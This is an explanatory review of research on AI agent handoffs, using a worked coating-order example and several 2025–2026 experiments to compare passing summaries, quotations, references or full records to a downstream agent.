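# Re-grounding downstream AI agents in original sources instead of upstream summaries

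## What a handoff passes on and what re-grounding changes

Re-grounding means letting an AI agent that continues another agent's work consult the documents, data or logs behind that work, rather than only a summary of it. Re-grounding is needed because a language model can take in only a limited number of tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. That limit is its context window. Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". The model calls a tool, such as a web search or a program that reads files, the tool's output joins the text in the window, and the model chooses its next call. On a long task, the outputs accumulate until the agent has to write a shorter version of the text and continue from that.

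A different agent often continues the work. In one common arrangement, an orchestrator, or lead agent, divides a task among subagents and works from what they send back. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes such a system, in which subagents search the web in parallel and each condenses its findings for the lead agent. A subagent may go through tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000. In the other arrangement, a successor, which may be the same model with an empty context window, takes over when the first agent's window is nearly full. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026), an experiment with an office-assistant agent, includes an example of the instruction that triggers such a takeover. The agent must write down what the user asked, what it has done, what it found and what remains, but it need not record the conditions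 under which the findings hold.

In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) uses the term "handoff" for when one agent condenses its findings into a brief note and the next agent works from that note without having seen the material behind it. The agent that did the earlier work is the upstream agent, and the one that continues, combines or acts on that work is the downstream agent. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* that a handoff transfers responsibility along with information, since the downstream agent may use what it receives as a premise for its next action.

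### A coating for a harbour

Suppose ten test reports on anti-corrosion coatings run to 30,000 tokens each, perhaps fifty pages. An upstream agent reads them and writes a 300-token summary of each. A downstream agent must then order a coating for a harbour using 3,000 tokens of summaries instead of the 300,000 tokens in the reports.

In one report, the laboratory found that a coating cut corrosion by 40 per cent in fresh water. It had not finished the sea-water test. The upstream agent included the 40 per cent figure in its summary but left out that the result was for fresh water only. If no other coating in the ten summaries has a better figure, the downstream agent has good reason to order this one for a structure that will stand in salt water.

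The downstream agent's reasoning contains no error, and nothing in the 3,000 tokens would lead it to suspect a gap. The upstream agent was not obviously careless either. The omission would not have mattered for a jetty on a lake, and the agent may have written its summaries before anyone mentioned a harbour. Anthropic's engineers warn in their guide that aggressive compression can remove details whose importance appears only later.

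### How often conditions go missing

The cleanest test of this kind of loss is an experiment on privacy. In *Facts Without Rules*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) wrote 36 short scenarios from seven kinds of office work, including scheduling, medical administration and customer support. Each has a transcript that mixes facts the next agent needs with sensitive ones, and includes phrases, called boundary markers, that limit how someone may use a fact. Of the 72 markers, 24 restrict who may hear something, 24 forbid a particular disclosure and 10 attribute a fact to a private source. The other 14 are hedges, such as a note that a cause is probable but "not confirmed", and are the most similar to the unfinished sea-water test.

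A language model then turned the transcripts into handoffs. With five formats, from an open-ended summary to a schema with fixed fields, and four routes by which the text could reach the next agent, there were 720 possible combinations, and the team ran 180 of them on each model. It ran another 72 handoffs per model capped at 40 or 25 words. A separate model graded each marker and each needed fact as preserved (1), paraphrased (0.75), weakened (0.35) or absent (0), and the survival score is the average grade. The grader agreed with human labels on 92 per cent of a 100-item sample. Each cell below gives the survival score for the markers, then for the needed facts.

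| Model | Baseline (180 handoffs) | 40-word limit | 25-word limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.954 / 0.994 | 0.919 / 0.990 | 0.690 / 0.997 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 0.880 / 0.980 | 0.774 / 0.979 | 0.580 / 0.972 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.915 / 0.986 | 0.711 / 1.000 | 0.557 / 0.977 |
| Unnamed flagship model | not run | not run | 0.526 / 0.983 |

At 25 words, the three named models dropped between 25 and 39 per cent of the markers outright but none of the needed facts. Hedges did worse than the average marker, at 0.482 with GPT-5-mini and 0.375 with DeepSeek-R1-32B. The flagship's score suggests that using a stronger model does not solve the problem.

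It is less clear why the markers are lost first. One test examined whether models treat facts as substance and caveats as framing. Relabelling the markers from context to instructions, with their content unchanged, changed their survival by at most about 0.07 in either direction.

The loss matters because downstream agents did not make up for it. When a handoff included a sensitive fact without its marker, GPT-5-mini disclosed the fact in 48 of 48 outputs and DeepSeek-R1-32B in 37 of 48. With an explicit marker, the counts fell to 2 and 1. The marker's wording also made a large difference. In a separate run with graded phrasings, the models disclosed the fact in 35 and 24 of 48 outputs when told to "use discretion", but in 6 and 5 when told "please consider not disclosing". A condition can therefore reach the next agent and still have little effect. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang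 and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports binding requirements that survived a handoff only as remarks.

It is uncertain how far these numbers apply to fifty-page test reports. The transcripts average 29 words, so a 25-word limit leaves little room for anything but the facts, whereas a 300-token summary has ample room for "fresh water only". In open-ended summaries with no limit, GPT-5-mini scored 0.976 on markers and DeepSeek-R1-32B scored 0.781 (the figure of about 0.80 in the paper's abstract fits only the second). Most of the markers also restrict who may learn a fact, while the coating's condition limits where a test result applies. However, the loss was larger on material that the team had not written. When Wang and colleagues ran the same measurement on 493 agent traces from PrivacyLens, an existing privacy dataset, markers scored 0.47 in open-ended summaries and 0.28 in short ones.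 Facts stayed at 0.95 or above, but that score may be too high because the team derived those facts from the user's instruction.

The evidence on scientific results comes from older models, dating from 2023 to early 2025. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for shifts from a stated group to a whole category, from past tense to present, and from description to recommendation. On 100 clinical articles, the odds that a summary contained such a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high for the models as for expert writers (odds ratio 4.85, 95 per cent interval 3.06 to 7.70). Asking the models for accuracy did not help, and on abstracts it made broad conclusions more likely. Results varied widely between models. Claude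 models did best, with no significant difference from the original abstracts, but the comparison with experts did not include them. The coding also misses some omissions, since a summary can keep the past tense and still drop a condition such as "in fresh water".

The error is predictable enough that *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), a study on detecting false model output, includes instructions for producing it. The test text reports a 12 per cent rise in the use of a digital tool among retail clients in one region and one quarter. The expected faulty summary reports the 12 per cent rise but omits the client group, region and quarter.

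### What re-grounding adds

Re-grounding lets the harbour agent, or the agent that writes its summary, go back to the original source, meaning the document, data or tool output that a claim came from before any agent reworded it. Several other techniques look similar but would not reliably have caught the mistake.

In retrieval-augmented generation, the standard form of document retrieval, a system fetches the stored passages most similar to a query and gives them to the model. Re-grounding instead starts from a claim that an upstream agent has already made and finds the text that agent relied on. A search for harbour coatings might return ten relevant passages, none of them from the report behind the 40 per cent figure. Retrieval tools can fetch the right report for re-grounding if something in the handoff identifies it.

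Suppose instead that the upstream agent attaches a confidence label to its summary. It might correctly assign 95 per cent to the corrosion figure, because the fresh-water measurement was sound. A low score would not help much either. Shi and colleagues argue that a single number can show that an output is risky but often cannot show why, or which remedy fits. The harbour agent would know to be careful, but not that the problem was salt water.

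Re-grounding also differs from checking facts against the outside world, because it can establish only whether a claim agrees with its source. If the laboratory had misread its instruments, an agent that opened the report would find the same wrong figure there, and the claim would be faithful but false. Fact-checking can also miss an incomplete summary. Other published tests in fresh water might confirm the 40 per cent reduction, and a fact-checker who did not ask about the water would let the summary through.

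### Four things a handoff can carry

A handoff can include a summary, exact quotations, references, the full record, or any combination of these. The choice determines how much of the selection the upstream agent makes in advance and how much it leaves to the downstream agent, which knows what the decision is.

When a downstream agent receives only a summary, the upstream agent decides everything it sees from the source. The harbour agent gets 300 tokens per report and cannot ask for more.

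An exact quotation preserves the source's wording, but the upstream agent still chooses which passage to quote. Quoting a sentence from the coating report such as "Corrosion fell by 40 per cent in fresh water; sea-water exposure is not yet complete" would have added about twenty tokens and prevented the wrong order. Quoting only "Corrosion fell by 40 per cent" would not have prevented it, because those words omit that the result was for fresh water and that the sea-water test was unfinished.

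A reference is a stable address, such as a file path or an identifier, that the downstream agent can use to open stored material. Its locator is the part that points to the exact passage, row or field. Anthropic's engineers describe agents that keep file paths, stored queries and web links in their context and load the contents only when they need them. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) describes a stricter version, in which the handoff record consists largely of references to objects that no agent can alter, and the recipient must open the right version and recheck the evidence before acting. For the coating, a reference to the report and its results section might take twenty or thirty tokens, plus the length of whatever the agent opens, but it helps only if the agent opens the report.

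The part of a report that a reference points to also matters, because an abstract is itself a summary. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that, at least in some fields, a language model usually judged a paper's main result to be stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion. The study used one model and a small set of journals from a single publisher. Still, a harbour agent that opened only the first page of the coating report could easily take away the 40 per cent figure alone.

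The full record is the uncompressed log of what the upstream agent saw and did. In the coating case, it holds all ten reports as tool outputs, so it runs to at least 300,000 tokens. Anthropic's 2025 research system cut off its context at 200,000. The full record is also the original source for claims about the agent's own work, such as whether it opened the appendix with the sea-water schedule.

Researchers have begun to compare forms of handoff directly. *Handoff Debt* (2026) compares resuming interrupted coding tasks from the code alone with resuming them with structured notes or the raw event log. In *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same unfinished work with either the end of the transcript, a structured account of facts, commitments and remaining steps, or the complete history. On tasks that required continuing from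 earlier decisions, all six scored highest with the complete history, though GPT-5.4's gain over the structured account was under two points out of 100.

The record can go to the agent that writes the next summary instead of the agent that acts. This matters most in long chains of handoffs, where Liu traces most of the loss to summaries written from earlier summaries.

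## Giving the full record to the next agent or to the writer of the next summary

The full record can go to the downstream agent or only to the agent that writes the next summary. If the downstream agent receives it, the record stays in that agent's context window for the rest of the task, and the model processes it again at every step. A summary writer reads the record once per handoff and leaves the next agent's window nearly empty.

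Suppose the coating order takes long enough to pass from one agent to a second and then a third. If the first summary drops "in fresh water" and each later agent works only from the summary it received, none of them can restore the phrase. An agent that can open the ten reports has a chance to restore the condition when the harbour comes up.

Many agents in use do not give the summary writer the full record. In *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, Min and Chen (2026) name Claude Code, Codex, OpenClaw and Hermes Agent among the systems that periodically replace an agent's history with a summary. In the process they describe, the model that writes each new summary reads the previous summary and whatever has happened since, so it sees anything older only in compressed form.

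### Eight lives in a world with hidden rules

Liu's experiment measures the two interventions separately. On a real task, it is hard to tell whether the writer of a poor note did not know something or knew it and left it out, so Liu built 56 small text games, called worlds, each with a finite list of rules that a grader can compare with any note. In each play-through, called a life, the agent repeatedly reads a screen of text and replies with a few actions until it reaches the goal, runs out of moves or triggers a rule that ends the game. Nobody tells the agent the goal. Five marks on the screen show its progress, and the score for a life is the highest mark it reaches.

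One world has two dials, two buttons and four lamps. Two of the lamps can be off, dim, bright or blinking, which indicates how the agent must set the dials. The first button starts a timed operation. The second completes it, but only if the dials match and the agent has made one further move beforehand. If three moves pass without a correct completion, everything stops. The screen doesn't show these rules. The rules still apply in the next life, but the layout is different, so a memorised sequence of moves is almost useless to the next player.

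For every world, Liu wrote a note of at most 300 characters stating all the rules. The weakest of the six models in the study reached the goal in 95.8 per cent of lives with that note, compared with 0.6 per cent without it. A 300-character note can therefore hold enough information to reach the goal, and the models can act on it.

The main comparison is between four ways of playing eight lives in a row. The scores below are for GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, averaged over lives five to eight on the ten worlds where its handoffs lost the most.

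| Condition | What the player has from earlier lives | What the note's writer reads | Score (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relay (R) | a 300-character note | the previous note and its own life | 1.65 |
| Compaction relay (C) | a 300-character note | the same, plus the record of every earlier life | 3.47 |
| Record relay (F) | the record of every earlier life | there is no note | 4.29 |
| Memory (M) | its own complete conversation | there is no note | 4.24 |

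A new agent plays each life in the first three conditions, while a single agent plays all eight lives in the memory condition. The record contains the screens and actions but not the agent's reasoning.

Every model learned less in the relay than in the memory condition. Across all the worlds each model played, the gap ranged from 0.26 to 0.67 marks, which is 19 to 48 per cent of what the model gained from its own history. After eight agents, the chain had reached the level a single agent reached after two and a half to four lives.

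### Dividing the loss into three parts

Each condition in the table differs from its neighbour in one respect, so the total loss splits exactly:

M − R = (M − F) + (F − C) + (C − R)

The first bracket shows the loss from changing the agent, because the record relay and the memory condition both keep every screen and action. The second shows the loss from one compression, since the writer has the whole record and the player gets a 300-character summary of it. The third shows the loss from repeated compression, because only the writer's access to the earlier lives changes, while the length limit, the request to the writer and what the player can see stay the same.

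For GPT-6.1 Sol, the total loss is 4.24 − 1.65 = 2.59 marks. Changing the agent accounts for 4.24 − 4.29 = −0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. One compression accounts for 4.29 − 3.47 = 0.82, and repeated compression accounts for 3.47 − 1.65 = 1.82, or 70 per cent of the total. Liu ran the same four conditions on two more OpenAI models, each on its own ten worst worlds.

| Model | Change of agent | One compression | Repeated compression | Repeated compression as share of loss |
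|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.05 | 0.82 | 1.82 | 70% |
| GPT-6 Astra | −0.49 | 0.72 | 1.08 | 82% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 40% |

The 82 per cent for GPT-6 Astra somewhat overstates the intervention's benefit. New Astra agents that read the record scored about half a mark higher than the agent that had lived through the same number of lives. That difference is a negative term in the total Liu divides by, so it makes the percentage larger. With the record relay as the ceiling instead, writing from the record recovers 60 per cent of the gap for Astra, 69 per cent for Sol and 47 per cent for Terra. By that measure Sol benefits more than Astra, but repeated compression still lowers both models' scores more than a single compression does.

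Choosing the ten worlds with the largest loss also exaggerates the effect somewhat, because the relay will have done badly on some of them by chance. The wider runs help check this. On all 56 worlds, writing from the record raised GPT-6.1 Sol's score from 3.77 to 4.16, recovering 0.39 (95 per cent interval 0.15 to 0.64) of the 0.64 marks lost. On 29 worlds, GPT-6 Astra recovered 0.45 of the 0.54 marks lost. With the easy worlds included, writing from the record gains fewer marks but still recovers most of the loss.

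### Observations that no single writer can interpret

Liu's explanation is that some rules take several lives to discover. Suppose an agent in one life finds that a setting of 3 works while a lamp is bright, and a different agent in another life finds that 1 works while the lamp is dim. Neither observation looks like a rule on its own. An agent limited to 300 characters has little reason to mention the lamp's brightness, and if it leaves that out, a later agent can connect the two observations only by reading both records.

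The notes fit this account, since they preserved earlier conclusions fairly well but seldom added new ones. When a GPT-6.1 Sol note stated a rule correctly, the next note did so too in 89 per cent of cases. When a rule was missing, the next note supplied it in only 14 per cent. When a rule was wrong, the next note repeated the error in 60 per cent of cases and corrected it in 16 per cent. On the 12 worlds that Liu had graded, late notes contained 47 per cent of the rules with access to the record and 24 per cent without it. The loss was also larger in worlds that took longer to learn. It was 0.03 marks where GPT-6.1 Sol could reach the goal within two lives, and 1.01 where it needed more than four or never succeeded.

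*ConCise* (2026), which concerns question answering over several rounds of document retrieval, has a formal argument for why such losses do not heal. Let Z be the facts that a system finds in round k, and let σ_k, σ_k+1 and so on up to σ_t be its successive summaries. If each summary depends only on the one before it and on new documents, and if the new documents do not repeat the facts in Z, then the sequence from Z through the summaries is a Markov chain, meaning that each step depends on the past only through the step before. A standard result, the data processing inequality, then gives

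I(Z; σ_t) ≤ I(Z; σ_t−1) ≤ … ≤ I(Z; σ_k)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. What the summaries reveal about Z can stay level or fall, but it can never rise. A summary written from the record is outside this chain, because it depends on Z through the record and not through the earlier summaries. *ConCise* avoids the problem differently, by adding a short note each round and never rewriting the old ones, so its text grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

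The inequality does not give the size of the loss. Its assumption is also too strict for Liu's worlds, where a later life can show the same rule again, so an agent could in principle rediscover what an earlier note omitted. The 14 per cent figure suggests that this was uncommon.

The account also explains why better instructions hardly helped, since no instruction can make a writer include an observation from a life it never saw. When Liu asked GPT-6.1 Sol to revise the inherited note instead of writing a new one, the score on its ten worst worlds rose only from 1.65 to 1.98. Asking for a ledger of what was confirmed, ruled out and still open gave 1.57. At 600 characters, the ledger scored 1.95, against 2.48 for the plain request. At 1,500 characters, a request to mark what the agent had verified and record what it could not explain scored 3.49, against 3.83 for the plain request.

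Longer notes did help. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 3.83 with a 1,500-character note written without access to the record, compared with 3.47 with a 300-character note written from the record. Liu thinks the longer note partly replaces the record because it can include raw observations along with conclusions. Scores did not improve further at 3,000 characters. For the other two models, the short note written from the record did slightly better than the long one written without it, at 4.18 against 3.97 for GPT-6 Astra and 2.37 against 2.31 for GPT-5.6 Terra. A longer summary is a reasonable fallback for a system that has not kept its logs.

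GPT-5.6 Terra gained less from the record because it was worse at condensing it into a note. Its agents scored 0.92 marks higher when they played from the record than when they played from a note written by another Terra agent who could see the record. Terra also worked out fewer rules, and an agent that can't find a rule in the evidence can't put it in a note. Across all 56 worlds, it averaged 3.07 with its whole history, against 4.68 with the designer's note.

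These are small artificial games, and Liu does not claim that the size of the loss carries over to real work. Five of the six models come from OpenAI, including all three with the complete split, and the code is not public. The order of the parts is more likely to carry over than the size of the loss, and other researchers have tested it in quite different tasks.

### One compression and many in other tasks

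Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, studied agents that keep a store of general lessons from past tasks. A model either wrote the lessons in a single pass over all the past runs or revised them as the same runs arrived in batches. On ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, agents scored 17 to 38 points lower with the lessons revised in batches than with those written in a single pass.

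To rule out the possibility that the agent had simply failed to work out the answers, the team took 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory and supplied the correct solution at every update. Accuracy stayed at 100 per cent with lessons from a single pass, but fell to 52.6 per cent by the tenth round when the model revised its lessons after every puzzle. This drop overstates the effect, because the team had picked puzzles that the model happened to solve. On a wider set of 33 puzzles over ten repeat runs, GPT-5.4 averaged 58.5 per cent without memory and 38.5 per cent after ten rounds of revision. That fall of 20 percentage points is probably the safer estimate, and it is still large for a memory built from correct answers.

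In Liu's worlds the writer never reached the rule, but here the model had the right answer and spoiled it through repeated rewriting. Zhang and colleagues found that it merged lessons from unlike tasks and dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied, as in the fresh-water error. More capable agents with full control over their own memory had the same problem. GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent without memory, rose to 80 with it, and had fallen to 68 by step 400. Agents that could choose to keep raw episodes did about twice as well as those that had to turn every episode into a lesson, though Zhang and colleagues accept that raw histories cannot grow for ever.

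*Detect, Remask, Repair* (2026) provides a smaller piece of evidence. It tests ways to update a summary after new developments in a story. Repairing only the outdated spans worked well when a number or status had changed. Rewriting the whole summary from the full text scored higher overall, because later evidence often changed the interpretation of an event and not just one detail.

A writer working from the record can still invent things. Min and Chen examined 667 summaries generated with OpenClaw's summary prompt, which are meant to cover decisions and open tasks as well as facts. They estimate that 67.7 per cent of the open tasks had no basis in any tool output or in the previous summary. In one case, a user had asked the agent to reply to a friend with movie titles "as per their request". The summary recorded this as an instruction to send the movie list, and the agent sent every title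 it had found, including those the friend had not asked for.

The model produced most of these unsupported entries anew each time, from history that it could read in full. Each summary had around four unsupported decisions and tasks, but only about a fifth of them reappeared in the next summary. Of 35 failed runs that Min and Chen traced, 29 failed on an action that carried out a specific summary entry, and 22 of those entries had no support in the tool outputs. Min and Chen used language models for the tracing, and the 67.7 per cent is an upper bound because the judging model tends to reject entries that do have support. Even so, the result is a reason to check the finished summary against the full record as well as to write it from that record.

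Both steps are possible only if the system has kept the record. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends storing the raw trace and noting which rules produced each condensed history. In its example, the trace shows that one service still calls a wrapper during a rollback, but the condensed history omits this, and the agent recommends removing the wrapper. An engineer who has the trace, and not just the faulty history, can change the rule for what to keep, rebuild the history from it and rerun the task.

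### Merging summaries with source passages alongside

The same question comes up when a document is too long for one pass. In hierarchical merging, a model summarises each chunk, then merges neighbouring summaries repeatedly until one remains. Each merge compresses text that a model has already compressed. Ou and Lapata (2025) tried giving the merging model some of the original text as well, in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*.

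They tested the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 on 151 sets of US court documents, averaging 156,000 tokens, and 194 recent books, averaging 133,000. In the support condition, the model received the partial summaries to merge, along with source passages of similar length. In the replace condition, it received only the source passages. The scores below are for the larger model, with a separate program extracting the key sentences. The measure, PRISMA, breaks a summary into single facts and combines the share of those facts that an expert's summary supports with the share of the expert's facts that the summary covers.

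| What the merging model reads | Court documents | Books |
|---|---|---|
| Partial summaries only | 48.2 | 42.2 |
| Partial summaries and source passages | 49.7 | 45.6 |
| Source passages only | 42.7 | 23.5 |

Adding the passages raised scores a little, and the smaller model showed the same pattern. Removing the summaries lowered scores by much more, especially for books. Ou and Lapata found that summaries built from passages alone focused on casual dialogue and scene descriptions and missed main events. A passage describes one event at length, while a partial summary covers several in the same space. Giving the smaller model four times as much room for passages raised its score on books only from 23.3 to 27.9, well below the 38.4 it scored when it also had the summaries (both with passages found by a search program).

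Automatic measures that compare a summary with the source text rather than with an expert's summary ranked the methods in almost the reverse order. On books, one such measure, AlignScore, gave the larger model 57.8 with plain merging and 78.4 with one of the passages-only methods. The two rankings conflict less than they seem to, because a summary can agree closely with the source and still cover the wrong things, which only the comparison with an expert's summary penalises.

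Ou and Lapata also checked the claims in summaries of one novel by hand. The share of correct claims was 72.7 per cent with summaries and passages, 59.1 per cent with summaries only and 48.8 per cent with passages only. The first two percentages match 16 and 13 correct claims out of 22, so the difference may be three claims about one book. I put more weight on the table, where the gains are modest but consistent for this way of choosing passages. When the model had to cite its own supporting passages, support did slightly worse than plain merging on both collections.

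Like this experiment, Liu's compaction relay compares a summary plus its source with a summary alone, because the writer sees the previous note together with the records. Neither study suggests that a writer should discard the old summary.

### Letting the successor read everything

The clearest measurements of downstream agents that read the record themselves come from programming. *Handoff Debt* used 75 software repairs from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports with tests that show whether a repair works. One agent started each repair, and the researchers froze its work at up to three moments, for a total of 181 handoff points. The moments were the first change to the code, the first test result after that, and the first change after a failed test.

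A successor then continued from each point under four conditions. It always had the original bug report and the partly edited code. In the first condition it had nothing else, and in the other three it also received either the raw trace of the first agent's actions and their results, a free-form summary of that trace, or structured notes with fixed fields. The first agent was always Qwen3.6-27B, and the successor was Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-4-31B or Devstral-Small-2-24B. Each cell gives the share of tasks solved, the median number of agent events (actions and tool outputs) and the median total of prompt tokens.

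| What the successor receives | Qwen | Gemma | Devstral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 46.4% / 99 / 1.63M | 42.5% / 49 / 0.74M | 34.3% / 175 / 3.94M |
| Code and raw trace | 52.5% / 41 / 0.81M | 49.2% / 21 / 0.30M | 49.2% / 73 / 1.66M |
| Code and summary | 51.4% / 53 / 0.60M | 44.2% / 33 / 0.32M | 43.6% / 123 / 2.30M |
| Code and structured notes | 50.8% / 55 / 0.66M | 43.6% / 39 / 0.32M | 44.8% / 125 / 2.30M |

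In the code-only row, the successor had the original files but no account of the earlier work. The code is the best evidence of its own current state, but it does not show why the first agent changed a line, which tests it ran or what it had already tried. The successor had to rediscover all this, and took about twice as many events as with the raw trace, or more. Adding any of the three accounts cut total prompt tokens by 42 to 63 per cent. The files and an account of the work therefore serve different purposes, and the agents did best with both.

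The raw trace makes the first prompt long, at a median of 87,000 characters against about 10,000 for either kind of notes. It still saved tokens overall, because a model reprocesses its whole prompt at every call and the trace more than halved the number of events. For Qwen, however, the notes used fewer tokens than the trace. These totals exclude the tokens used to write the notes, so they slightly favor the notes.

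The effect on whether the successor solved the task is much less certain. With the raw trace, solved rates rose by 6.1 points for Qwen (p = 0.035), 6.6 for Gemma (p = 0.029) and 14.9 for Devstral (p < 0.001). The two kinds of notes made a statistically significant difference only for Devstral. The researchers ran nine such tests without correcting for multiple comparisons, and a standard correction would leave only Devstral's three results significant. The tests also assume that handoff points from the same task are independent, which they are not. The first agent had already solved 61 of the 181 tasks before the handoff, so the successor only had to preserve those solutions, which was easier. On the 110 that still needed finishing, no successor solved more than 28.2 per cent under any condition, and Gemma did slightly worse with notes than with the code alone.

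Individual repairs show why no form of handoff was best in every case. On one, only the successor with the raw trace succeeded, and the researchers think the exact history mattered there. On another, only the successor with structured notes succeeded, because the notes named the bug, the relevant test and what was uncertain about the partial fix. The researchers also saw successors get lost among old dead ends in the raw trace.

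### When a stronger agent inherits a weaker agent's record

Those dead ends matter more when the two agents differ in ability. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) switched between a weaker and a stronger model, in both directions, partway through each of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The pairs, weaker model first, were Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol. The incoming model always got the edited files. Depending on the condition, it also got the full record, a summary by the outgoing model, a summary it wrote itself after reading the record, or no account of the earlier work. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over seven switching points.

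| What the successor receives | Weak to strong, Claude | Weak to strong, GPT | Strong to weak, Claude | Strong to weak, GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full record | 69.2 | 67.5 | 65.6 | 81.0 |
| Summary by outgoing model | 71.8 | 68.8 | 66.8 | 79.8 |
| Summary by incoming model | 69.6 | 68.8 | 63.7 | 80.4 |
| Edited files only | 72.4 | 79.7 | 60.9 | 75.4 |
| Strong model throughout | 79.2 | 83.7 | 75.8 | 85.8 |
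| Weak model throughout | 60.7 | 58.7 | 54.6 | 63.6 |

A weaker model taking over from a stronger one did better with some account of the earlier work than with the files alone. A stronger model taking over from a weaker one did best with only the files, by a wide margin for GPT. For Claude, giving the stronger model the weaker one's full record also cost $1.61 per task. Discarding the weaker model's work and starting again with the stronger one would have been more successful and cost $0.90, including the discarded work.

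The differences between the full record and the two summaries are small, at most 2.6 points, and each configuration ran only once per task, so the results do not establish that a summary beats the record. They do show that the record is not automatically the better choice, and that having the successor write its own summary from the record had no consistent advantage over a summary by the outgoing model. The work was compressed only once and the successor still had the task description, so this does not test the repeated loss that Liu measured.

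It is harder to explain why the record harmed the stronger model here when new agents in Liu's record relay read theirs without harm. Ganz and colleagues suggest that a strong model may anchor on a weak model's wrong turns. The records also differed. Liu's left out the earlier agents' reasoning and covered games that had already ended, and the player and its predecessor were the same model. In *Handoff Debt*, the prompt labelled the trace as a previous agent's history and told the successor to verify it. Ganz and colleagues passed on the weaker model's reasoning word for word without saying that another model had produced it, so the successor had no explicit sign that the mistakes were not its own. None of the three experiments varied the label or the reasoning separately, though that would be easy to do.

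## Passing references that the next agent can open

An agent that receives the full record from the previous agent has to process all of it, including dead ends. A system can instead store the record and the original sources, and hand over a summary with references to them. The next agent then opens only the passages its decision depends on.

### The coating order with references

In the coating case, before any agent writes anything, the system saves an exact copy of each of the ten test reports as it arrives. Each copy gets an identifier, such as coating-07, a version number and a hash, which is a short string that a program computes from the file's contents. Changing one character of the report gives a different hash, so two agents can compare hashes to confirm that they have read the same text.

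The upstream agent then writes its 300-token summaries and adds a locator to every claim. "Cuts corrosion by 40 per cent" might have the locator "coating-07, version 1, section 4.2". The summary still leaves out the fresh water, because adding a locator does not change what the upstream agent treats as important.

The downstream agent receives the ten summaries and two tools. One searches the stored reports and returns the locators of matching passages, and the other returns the text at a given locator. Because the coating is for a harbour, the agent opens section 4.2 before ordering the leading candidate. There it finds the fresh-water condition and the unfinished sea-water test. It can then search the other nine reports for sea-water results and use them to compare the coatings.

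Finally, the read tool logs each passage the agent opened, with the version and the time. Anyone who questions the order later can see whether the agent opened section 4.2 or relied on the summary. The tool, not the agent, should keep this log, because an agent's summary of its own work can be wrong, as Min and Chen found.

The upstream agent still influences what the next agent reads. If it had left a coating out of its summaries, the harbour agent would have no locator to follow and would find that coating only by searching.

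### What Anthropic and Cognition recommend

Anthropic's engineers recommend part of this design in an appendix to their 2025 account of the research system. Subagents save their work in external storage and pass "lightweight references" to the lead agent, so that findings do not change each time an agent restates them. The engineers consider the pattern especially suitable for code, reports and data visualisations, but they do not report measuring its effect. They do report that a multi-agent system outperformed a single agent by 90.2 per cent on an internal research test, but that comparison does not isolate the effect of references.

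In this pattern a subagent stores its own output, not the original source. If a subagent saved a report on the ten coatings, later agents could read it without further loss. But if the report omitted "fresh water", they could recover that condition only if the system had also saved the laboratory's document. In Anthropic's system, a separate CitationAgent links claims to documents by searching for the passage behind each claim. It does this after the lead agent has finished its research, so the locators help the reader check the result more than they help the lead agent reach it.

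Yan (2025) of Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, argued instead in *Don't Build Multi-Agents* that agents should share their full traces and not just individual messages. In his example, two subagents build parts of a copy of the game Flappy Bird. Even if both know the overall task, they may produce a bird and a background in clashing styles because neither sees the other's unstated choices. References to source documents do not solve this, since the upstream agent might have excluded three coatings on price without mentioning it, and no test report would show that. A system could store the trace as another document, but the harbour agent would have to suspect a hidden choice before it looked there.

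Yan argues from experience with products and gives no measurements. He accepts that some tasks become too long for the context window. For those, he suggests a dedicated model that compresses the history, which he says is hard to get right.

Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, partly revised this position. He now supports systems in which several agents contribute to a task but only one makes changes. He still advises sharing as much context as possible. When a cheaper model consults a stronger one, Cognition gives the stronger model a copy of the cheaper model's whole context. If the cheaper model never opened an important file, the copy will not contain it. Yan writes that the stronger model should then tell the cheaper one to read the file and ask again, though models tend to guess.

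Yan makes an exception for code review. Cognition found that its reviewer works best when it shares no context with the agent that wrote the code. The reviewer starts from the changes themselves, which are the original source for judging whether the code is right, and looks up anything else it needs in the repository. On code that Devin wrote, it finds an average of two bugs per set of changes, about 58 per cent of them severe. Yan gives no equivalent figures for a reviewer that has the coder's context, so the claim that a clean start works better remains a judgement. It is consistent with the result from Ganz and colleagues, in which a stronger model did best with the edited files and no account of the weaker model's work.

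### Moving large tool outputs into files

Single agents also use references, because one tool call can fill much of a context window. The coding agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) originally kept every output in its history, and one run of a test suite could take up 30,000 tokens. It now moves any output longer than 8,000 characters out of the conversation. The paper reports that typical sessions now run for 30 to 40 turns before the history needs compressing, up from 15 to 20. This figure doesn't measure how often the agent succeeds.

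In *Solving Context Window Overflow in AI Agents* (2025), Labate, Azevedo and colleagues at IBM put a wrapper around each tool. When a tool produces a large output, the wrapper stores it and gives the model a path that combines the tool's name with a unique identifier. The model can pass this path to another tool, whose wrapper replaces it with the stored data before the tool runs.

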